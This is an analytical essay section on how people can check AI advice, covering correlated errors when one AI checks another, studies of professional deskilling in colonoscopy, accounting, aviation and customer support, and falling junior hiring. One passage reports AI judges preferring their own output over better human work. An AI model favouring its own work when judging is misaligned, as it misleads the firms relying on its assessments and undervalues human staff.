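No proof checker like Lean exists for a diagnosis or an interest-rate decision. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but in medicine and policy many of the mistakes are in the premises. A good outcome doesn't prove that the advice was right either. A patient who follows it and recovers might have recovered anyway, and a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Randomised trials help with treatments that many people receive, though they take years and need skilled people to run them. Trials can't test a country's decision to go to war, because the country can't try both options and compare the results.

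Forecasts are easier to score, but only when there are many of them. Suppose an AI system gives a 10% chance to each of many unrelated events that really have a 20% chance. An examiner who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 70 such events to have an 80% chance of noticing that the forecasts are too low. Company earnings might provide that many events, but wars between major powers won't, even over a whole career.

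Parts of the advice are still easy to check. A minister's assistant can look up a quotation, rerun a calculation or confirm that a cited law exists, and software can do much of this. But a briefing's central historical comparison can be bad even if every quotation in it is genuine. People who check only the easy parts may trust the rest for no good reason.

### Using one AI to check another

Where no formal check exists, the obvious substitute is a second AI system. Its value depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second will be wrong on about 10 of the 100 questions that the first got wrong. If they learned from similar data, the second might be wrong on 60 of them.

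| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| They disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

If people look into every disagreement and resolve it correctly, 10 errors get through with the first pair and 60 with the second. But the systems in the second pair agree 92% of the time, compared with 82% in the first, so a manager who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would choose the worse pair.

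In general, if each system has an error rate p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is 0.1 and ρ is about 0.56. Adding more systems of the same sort helps little. By a formula from survey statistics, averaging n correlated answers is worth as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Two of these systems are therefore worth about 1.3 independent ones and ten are worth about 1.7. However many are added, they are never worth more than about 1.8. The correlation here is invented, but the overlap that Shi and colleagues found shows that real models share mistakes.

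AI judges may also favour AI work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A firm that let such a model choose between human and AI drafts could end up with the worse draft. Its staff would then appear, from its records, to add nothing, which would be a reason to employ fewer of them and could lead the firm to rely more on AI.

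A second system is more useful if it has to produce evidence instead of a verdict. If it reports a bug in a program, it can supply an input that makes the program fail, and a person can try that input. This doesn't help when the system reports no errors. To learn how reliable that report is, someone has to plant realistic errors and count how many the system finds, and knowing which errors are realistic takes expertise.

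### Which checking skills can shrink

It would probably do little harm if people got worse at following long proofs line by line, recalculating totals and matching quotations to their sources. Programs do these jobs more reliably, and they don't have to rely on the AI system that gave the advice. Some specialists would still have to build and repair those programs.

It would be much riskier to lose the ability to notice what advice leaves out, question its premises, and judge it before the outcome is known. No machine does this independently yet, and a second AI system is only a partial replacement. Far more people also need these skills than need to read formal mathematics. Once experts have vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, every later proof can use it, whereas a doctor must judge whether advice fits each new patient.

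Even in mathematics, someone has to be able to understand the statements being proved. Mathematicians have mostly learned what definitions mean by proving things with them. If AI does the proving, newcomers may need another way to learn to notice details such as whether a definition includes zero.

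## Studies of professionals who work with automation

In every colonoscopy, the doctor has to notice things that nobody has pointed out, which a proof checker cannot do. The doctor, called an endoscopist, guides a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, small growths on the bowel's lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Many clinics now use an AI system that analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

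Colonoscopy has produced some of the best evidence on what happens to professionals' skills after they start using AI, because clinics already measure doctors' performance and can switch the AI off to see how they do alone. The measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Studies in Poland, Japan and Norway reached different conclusions about what happens to doctors' skills.

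### A fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics then used AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

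The detection rate in these unaided colonoscopies fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). If the patients were equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, the doctors were missing them in about one extra patient in 17. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, although the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

But the patients in the two periods may well have differed. Poland suspended its national bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more people off their waiting lists. They performed 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. The later unaided group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but was also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of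 patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60. That adjustment can't correct for age differences within each age group, or for the reasons for the examination, which were unknown for 37% of patients.

The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Since AI usually raises detection, either the doctors had become so much worse that AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The difference is small enough to be chance, so this is only weak evidence.

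Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest. They also fell more among the five women doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose change from 25.2% to 22.4% could easily be chance. Nothing in the study explains why AI would affect women more, but the women started from a much higher rate.

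Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find polyps. They were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. Doctors could presumably break a habit of waiting for the AI to mark polyps faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

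In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less worrying explanation, which they call skill reallocation. If the AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor can focus less on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this is harmful only if clinics fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish data do not show that the doctors got better at anything else. In a reply printed beside the letter, members of the Polish team say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

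### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for much longer, from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. There were 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers matched similar patients across the two kinds of room, leaving 2,356 in each group.

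The researchers tracked detection with a running tally that rises when a doctor does better than expected and falls when the doctor does worse. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced kept improving in the rooms without it. Doctors who had started below 25% showed no significant change in those rooms.

This result is more reassuring than one from a three-month study, but the study could easily have missed a modest loss. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and the hospital had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. If the doctors would have improved by four points without AI but improved by only two with it, the tally would still have risen. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomed the results but noted that the study included no beginners and that developers of the AI system were on the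 research team.

Henry and East (2026) raise a different problem in their published criticism, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They noticed that doctors at the Japanese hospital had found more of the dangerous growths when the AI was off. The doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI and 0.7% with it. Henry and East suggest that the AI's boxes may distract doctors by drawing their attention to tiny, mostly harmless polyps. A doctor could then keep a good detection rate while missing more of the dangerous growths.

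*Reply to Henry and East* (2026) answers that the numbers are small and that AI mainly helps doctors find smaller, subtler growths. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so AI was unlikely to help with them. The reply argues that the gap more likely reflects unmeasured differences between the two groups of patients. But its figures are hard to reconcile. It counts 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, but 31 out of 2,356 patients is 1.3%, not 1.8%. With these counts and the published group sizes, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred, much weaker evidence than the reported one in a thousand. The counts for high-grade adenomas, the kind closest to becoming cancer, are nearly equal, at 79 and 72.

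The doctors found at least as many serious growths without the AI, so none of this suggests that they had lost unaided skill. But Henry and East are right that a change in what people notice may not show up in a single score.

### Taking the AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing for a lasting loss. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

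Their measure was the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 millimetres or larger.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, found more polyps while they had the AI. Almost none of that gain remained afterwards once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. Without the adjustment, the doctors seem to have kept over half of it, but three of the seven did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. All three had below-average rates in the first phase, so the better performers counted for more at the end. As in several of the trials with students, the AI improved performance but had no clear effect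 on what people could later do alone.

The experienced doctors' rate barely changed at any point. Their results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2 or 3, and the Polish results are compatible with a fall as small as 1.6 points. A real fall of 3 points, for example, would fit both studies, even though only one of them reports deskilling.

The Norwegian study was also less likely to detect a change than its planning figure suggests. Pedersen and colleagues planned for an 87% chance of detecting a five-point change, but only with all 13 doctors counted as one group. The study reports its main results separately for experienced and inexperienced doctors, and the planned numbers gave each group only about a 60% chance of detecting a change that size. The experienced group ended up larger than planned. By a rough calculation, it had nearly a 90% chance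 of detecting a six-point fall like the one in Poland, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall.

A more basic reason the experienced doctors might not have deskilled is that they may have made little use of the AI. It didn't help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Doctors who ignored it would have kept practising their own skills. The study therefore provides little evidence about experienced doctors who do come to depend on AI.

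The Norwegian study counted only polyps that doctors judged by eye to be at least 5 millimetres across. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients after AI arrived, but they found just as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before. If AI makes doctors worse mainly at spotting the smallest growths, the Norwegian measure would not show it. That loss would be less worrying, because tiny polyps rarely become dangerous.

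### What the three studies support together

| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | What counted as a find | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all experienced | On days with the AI switched off, in the first months | An adenoma | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no beginners | In half the rooms, over three years | An adenoma | Held steady or improved |
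| Pedersen and colleagues | 13, seven inexperienced | After the AI was gone | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the Polish ones because the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Detection might drop while people are used to having help and recover once they know it has gone. This fits the idea that the Polish doctors had lost focus rather than skill. The explanation fits the Japanese study less well, because those doctors also switched back and forth and didn't get worse, though they had three years to adapt.

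The simplest alternative is that AI had no effect on unaided skill and the Polish patient population changed. The three studies can't rule this out, but they make it unlikely that experienced endoscopists suffer a large, lasting loss within the first year or so. This useful finding gets less attention than the Polish one. In the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez reports the Polish fall as the evidence on unaided detection and omits the other two studies, but classes the evidence as a weak signal.

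The design of all three studies also made deskilling less likely, because it kept the doctors in practice. The doctors in Poland and Japan kept working without AI throughout, and those in Norway did between 69 and 312 colonoscopies each with AI before they stopped using it. None of the studies tested what happens when a hospital leaves the AI on for ten years.

Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied the US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. The administration gave AI to 42 randomly chosen facilities while 97 others waited for it. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they didn't.

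Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials may have made AI look better than it was, because the unaided doctors in them might also have got used to AI and done worse without it. In the veterans' study, the comparison doctors worked at facilities without the devices, and doctors with AI still did about five points better. So the benefit is probably real, at least there. After adjustment, doctors with AI also found about as many sessile serrated lesions, a kind of flat growth, as they had before. The AI didn't help them find these more often, so if they had stopped searching for themselves, we might expect them to have found fewer.

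Dominitz and colleagues did not test anyone with the AI switched off, and they say that its effect on unaided skill "remains undetermined". Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News, in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, that the VA had decided, based on the results, to buy AI for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. This is good for patients if the extra adenomas the AI finds matter, but it will soon make the effect on unaided skill harder to determine, because it removes the comparison group that researchers would need.

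### How a firm's accountants lost a routine skill

The colonoscopy studies cover between six months and about three and a half years. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) covers a much longer period, at a firm whose accountants had relied on automated software for more than a decade. The software did the accounts for fixed assets, which are long-lasting property, such as machinery, whose cost a business spreads over several years. The accountants remained responsible for the figures the software calculated.

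Nobody noticed the loss while the software was running, because it produced the entries every month, clients got their accounts, and managers had no reason to ask whether the staff could have done the same work by hand. The more the accountants relied on the software, the more complacent they and the firm became. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a decline in the accountants' awareness of what the software was doing, in the upkeep of their own competence, and in their assessment of its output, which is the same thing as the capacity to check it.

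The loss became apparent when the firm stopped using the software. An earlier paper on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, describes disruption to the accountants' daily work and to the firm's processes. In *AI and skillsets*, iTnews reports Rinta-Kahila's account that the firm dropped the software during a reorganisation, the accountants found they could no longer do the task, and clients were affected. The software hadn't made a mistake, but if it had, the same accountants would have been expected to catch it.

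The staff and the firm recovered, using various coping strategies. Recovery was probably easier than it would be for many skills, because the rules for spreading the cost of a machine are in textbooks and accounting standards, and accountants elsewhere were still applying them. A skill that consists mostly of tacit knowledge would be harder to rebuild, particularly if every firm had automated it at the same time.

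This case comes closer than any of the colonoscopy studies to showing a loop, in which relying on software weakens people's grasp of the work, leaving them less able to question the software and so more reliant on it. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues inferred the loop from one firm's history and did not measure it. They had no comparable firm without the software, and no tests of the accountants' skill from before it arrived. Over more than ten years, some accountants must also have joined after the software did. Some of the apparent deskilling may therefore be "never-skilling", because these accountants may never have learned the task.

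### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for longer than people in most professions, and flight simulators let researchers test them without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft manually and scan the instruments fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, and without the usual aids they made more mistakes in tracking the aircraft's position, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

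This pattern is worrying for AI advice, because advice replaces thinking rather than hand control. Recognising a failed instrument is also a form of checking. But Casner and colleagues found that pilots did worse on these tasks if their minds had wandered more while the automation was flying. This suggests that people who actively follow what a machine is doing may keep more of the skill than people who don't. The finding is only a correlation among 16 pilots, and those whose minds wander less may be better at navigation for other reasons.

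*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that manual flying skill also suffers without recent practice. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and the researchers measured how far each strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots strayed further than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

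The two studies are compatible, because a pilot can fly well enough to satisfy an examiner and still be measurably less precise than a colleague who lands more often. With 126 pilots and an exact measure, Haslbeck and Hoermann could detect differences that a smaller study would miss. Their comparison is better evidence about practice than about automation, because both groups flew highly automated aircraft, while long-haul pilots make fewer flights and so get fewer chances to land. Pilots also didn't end up on long-haul routes at random, although it's hard to see why airlines would send their less precise pilots there.

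The most important result for checking capacity is that long experience didn't make up for a lack of recent practice. A profession can't assume that senior members who were once skilled still are. Regular practice also seems a plausible remedy, and aviation already has rules about it, but neither study retrained its pilots to see how quickly they regained their skills.

### Customer-service workers who kept their gains

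AI can also leave people better at their jobs when the AI is no longer working. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose company gave some of them an AI assistant before others. The assistant read customers' messages and suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least skilled and least experienced gained most.

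When the assistant failed, workers who had been using it still dealt with customers faster than they had before it arrived. They had evidently learned from its suggestions. The assistant had picked up patterns from the conversations of the company's best workers, so it could pass on knowledge that a new employee might otherwise have needed a good mentor to get. The workers' speed during outages is direct evidence against the assumption in Ide's model that novices learn nothing from AI.

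The support workers' job probably helped, because they saw each suggestion in full, decided whether to send it, and often found out within minutes whether it had solved the customer's problem. They also stayed responsible for the whole conversation. In contrast, an endoscopist with AI sees a box but no explanation, and the accountants saw only finished entries.

But the data from the outages showed how fast people worked, not whether they could notice a wrong suggestion. A worker who has memorised a hundred good replies will be faster without the assistant, but may be no better at recognising when one of those replies would harm a customer. The assistant barely sped up the most skilled workers, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Their conversations were the ones worth copying, so if they start sending the assistant's replies instead of their own, the company may have fewer new ideas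 for training the next version.

### People who have only ever worked with AI

Almost everyone in these studies learned the job before the automation arrived, or worked beside people who had. The colonoscopy studies looked at experienced doctors, so they can show deskilling but not what happens to someone who never learned to look for polyps without AI marking them on the screen.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study, compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. It examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor performed after training, all without AI. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more flat, serrated growths (12.5% against 7.1%) and seem to have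 spent about a minute longer looking, although many records did not include the time.

Orzeszko and colleagues think the AI's false alarms may have helped. A trainee who has to decide whether each box the AI draws contains a real polyp gets constant practice at checking its output, and may learn to examine the bowel more carefully. If so, trainees could learn more from an AI that makes visible mistakes than from one that seldom does.

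Although the study has 6,000 patients, its comparison of training methods depends on only six doctors. Earlier research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite found detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees. If doctors' underlying rates typically differ from the average by about 6 percentage points, two groups of three will often differ by 5 points even with identical training. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to their training, and they had different mentors. The result justifies a proper trial and should reduce confidence that training with AI must produce worse doctors.

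Even these three doctors don't belong to the generation at issue. They completed at least 500 colonoscopies under human supervision and then 1,000 more unaided. A doctor who trains with AI today may never do any of that unaided work. An editorial on the veterans' study, which Calafiore (2026) describes in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that AI could become a crutch that causes gaps in trainees' skill and hides them until someone takes the AI away. The study's figures show how AI could hide such gaps. Among doctors who had found adenomas in fewer than 40% of patients, 55% of those with AI reached that benchmark, compared with 20% of those without. A hospital that looks only at detection rates achieved with AI can't tell which of these doctors would reach 40% without it.

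No study has followed a whole cohort of professionals who learned with AI, have always worked with it, and had teachers who did the same. One of the first such studies could be in colonoscopy, since trainees at some hospitals will now have AI from their first day. To find out what these trainees can do without it, the hospitals would have to switch it off for some examinations and record those results separately.

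## Records of hiring, public knowledge and review capacity

Doctors who train with AI still get a training place, but employers in some other occupations may be cutting the junior jobs in which people learn. A profession that takes on fewer beginners now will have fewer people able to check AI advice later. Those people will also need data that doesn't come from an AI system. Figures on jobs, surveys and reviewers are plentiful, but working out how much of any decline AI has caused is much harder.

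### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. Software development is in the most exposed group, and cleaning is in the least exposed.

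Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

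By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is still widening. Earlier versions of the paper reported 13% and then 16%, but those figures are not directly comparable with the new 19% because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm.

Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Those who already have jobs can keep learning, but fewer are joining them. The decline is largest in occupations where records of requests to Anthropic's Claude suggest that people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Where people mainly use AI to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising.

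Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ far more graduates than other occupations, and when the researchers adjust for this, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halves from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second set of firms, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted figures are the better estimates. But if AI is replacing graduates because it is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

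The pandemic also makes the trend harder to read. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the 2020 gain, returning exposed occupations to roughly their old position by November 2022. The remaining 17 came after that.

The firms in the ADP data may not be typical either. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap that opened between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data, and the survey result is compatible with no gap. The two sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed occupations doing better than others. So the evidence of fewer junior jobs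 is fairly good for fields like software and banking, but much weaker for hospitals and schools.

### Firms that adopted AI

A second approach compares firms instead of occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use LinkedIn CVs from 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. The 10,433 firms that had done so by March 2025 were less than 4% of the total but had about 16% of the jobs.

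Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022, then fell at the adopters. In the paper's May 2026 version, the estimated drop is about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment at the same firms kept growing. The result is about the same when Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors inside each firm, so a general slump at the adopters can't explain the drop. The main cause was again slower hiring.

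After 2023, firms that adopted AI became less likely to list tasks that AI can do in their job advertisements for juniors, with no similar change for seniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that juniors were getting senior tasks instead. If that is right, juniors at these firms are losing routine work without gaining much advanced work to learn from.

The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, though they can't test this with their data. If they are right, this would be an example of the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Hosseini and Lichtinger add that the drop may be temporary if firms expected too much of AI.

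A fall in junior jobs at firms that adopt AI doesn't establish a fall across the economy, because people who would have taken them may have found junior jobs elsewhere. Where they went matters a great deal in Ide's model, but Ide's only evidence on this is anecdotal reports that some graduates are joining smaller, mid-tier firms.

Government records don't depend on which employers use ADP or which workers keep a LinkedIn profile. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses US records that link employers to their workers. In the fifth of industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable.

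Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. This recovery mostly reflects a smaller workforce. Suppose a firm with 100 young workers hires 30 a year. If it shrinks to 80 and hires 24, its hiring rate is still 30%, but six fewer people a year are starting to learn the job.

### Remote work and a weak job market

The main rival explanation is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out in *The Broken Ladder* that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Junior staff are harder to supervise at a distance and may learn more slowly, so a firm that goes remote has a reason to prefer experienced people.

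Lambert and Schindler use records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. High exposure to AI, considered alone, predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior, and remote work alone predicts about the same fall. When they include both, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

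The timing fits too. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that the relative decline in junior hiring in its data began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with their payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They also looked separately at jobs that people can't do from home, some of which, such as bank teller and receptionist, are quite exposed to AI. Young workers have fared worse in the more exposed of these jobs too, which remote work can't easily explain. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they don't rule out large effects of AI on other parts of the job market. AI and remote work are probably both contributing to the decline, and no study has convincingly shown how much each accounts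 for.

Each junior who isn't hired reduces the future supply of checkers, whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic, because managers can learn to supervise and teach people remotely. They cite research in which software engineers who sat near their colleagues got about 18% more feedback, so bringing juniors and their mentors into the office on the same days might restore some of what a firm lost. That wouldn't help if machines now do the work juniors used to do.

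The job market was also weak for young people in general. The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) says that the deterioration across rich countries began before large language models came into wide use, and that current evidence does not show that AI caused it. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, blames a low rate of hiring across the economy and finds no large AI-related job losses in high-tech industries. When employers do little hiring or firing, people who don't have a job yet are hurt most.

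Interest rates began to rise in 2022, so they were another possible cause. Tucker estimates that they could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates made almost no difference, and the gap has kept widening since rates peaked.

In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, the economists Rodgers and Kassens compare several possible causes of rising unemployment among young workers, including falling demand for workers and rising demand for AI skills. According to Higher Ed Dive, they attribute about a third of the rise among 18- to 24-year-olds to the demand for AI skills. That third is not the share of jobs that AI has taken, because employers who want graduates with AI skills still want to hire graduates.

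### Studies that found nothing

Summer 2026 was a good time to look for an effect because new graduates were entering a job market in which many firms now used AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined US unemployment in June, July and August. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out.

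This is reassuring about unemployment, but it hardly conflicts with the payroll evidence. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a café counts as employed, but may never learn to check a financial model. The survey behind the unemployment rate is also too small to track young people in particular occupations precisely.

Other null results are harder to dismiss. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) review the evidence up to November. One study they describe, covering 110 economies, found that job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. In Germany, the link between AI exposure and young people's employment was negative but not statistically significant once researchers allowed for remote work and the recession. Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study that linked surveys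 of AI use to government employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

| Study | Whom it covers | Latest data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22–25, by occupation | June 2026 | Employment in exposed jobs 19% below that of peers |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Junior staff at US firms that adopted AI | 2025 | About 9% lower after six quarters |
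| Tucker | US workers aged 22–24, by industry and state | Mid-2025 | 12% lower in the most exposed fifth |
| Lambert and Schindler | New hires in four countries | 2025 | Little effect of AI after allowing for remote work |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates | August 2026 | No significant relative rise in unemployment |

US firms are probably hiring fewer beginners in the office jobs most exposed to AI, and AI is probably one of the reasons. How much it contributes is very uncertain, and the evidence is weaker outside the US.

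Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of entry-level staff. They also expected to hire fewer experienced people, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more of them, partly to oversee the AI.

In an experiment within the same survey, managers imagined needing extra capacity for either standardised tasks or tasks that require judgement. Those who imagined tasks that require judgement were less willing to use AI in place of a new junior, by about half a point on a five-point scale. This is mildly encouraging, because juniors probably learn more about checking from such tasks. But the question was hypothetical, so the managers had nothing at stake, and beginners may need some years of standardised work before anyone trusts them with tasks that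 require judgement.

The number of entry-level jobs can be a misleading measure of how many beginners are learning the work. *The Capability Transfer* cites data from the job site Indeed showing that 30% of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026 came from people with at least ten years' experience. If employers hire these applicants, hiring stays level while fewer beginners start to learn.

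### How long a hiring gap lasts

None of these records is long enough to show what happens to the number of experienced people, so the following example illustrates it with invented numbers. A profession hires 100 people a year. Everyone works for 40 years and takes 10 years to learn to check AI advice. The profession has 4,000 staff, of whom 3,000 have learned to check AI advice. It then halves its hiring for 25 years before returning to 100 people a year.

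| Years after the cut | All staff | Staff who can check | Change in staff who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 3,000 | None |
| 10 | 3,500 | 3,000 | None |
| 25 (hiring recovers) | 2,750 | 2,250 | −25% |
| 35 | 2,750 | 1,750 | −42% |
| 50 | 3,250 | 2,250 | −25% |
| 65 | 4,000 | 3,000 | None |

The number of people who can check AI advice stays the same for the first ten years, because everyone who qualifies in that time was hired before the cut and they exactly replace those who retire. A government that counted only qualified staff would not see a problem until ten years of reduced hiring had already passed.

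At year 25 the profession is a quarter short of qualified people, so it resumes normal hiring. The shortage still gets worse for another ten years, because people hired at year 25 can't check anything until year 35, and meanwhile large cohorts retire and small ones replace them. The number of qualified people falls to 42% below its starting level, stays there until year 40, and doesn't fully recover until year 65. Hiring twice as many people at year 25 would speed up the later recovery, but it wouldn't add any qualified people before year 35.

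Teaching gets harder at the same time. The profession starts with three qualified people for every trainee, but by year 35 it has 1,750 for 1,000 trainees, or fewer than two each. If good training needs three, the new cohorts will learn more slowly or less well, and the recovery will take longer than the table shows.

In the illustration, the fall in the number of qualified people is proportional to the fall in hiring. If hiring fell by 19% for 25 years instead of by half, the number of qualified people would be about 16% down at year 35. The 19% comes from the gap in the ADP data, but the result isn't a forecast, since that gap concerns employment compared with other occupations, and nobody knows whether it will last five years or 25.

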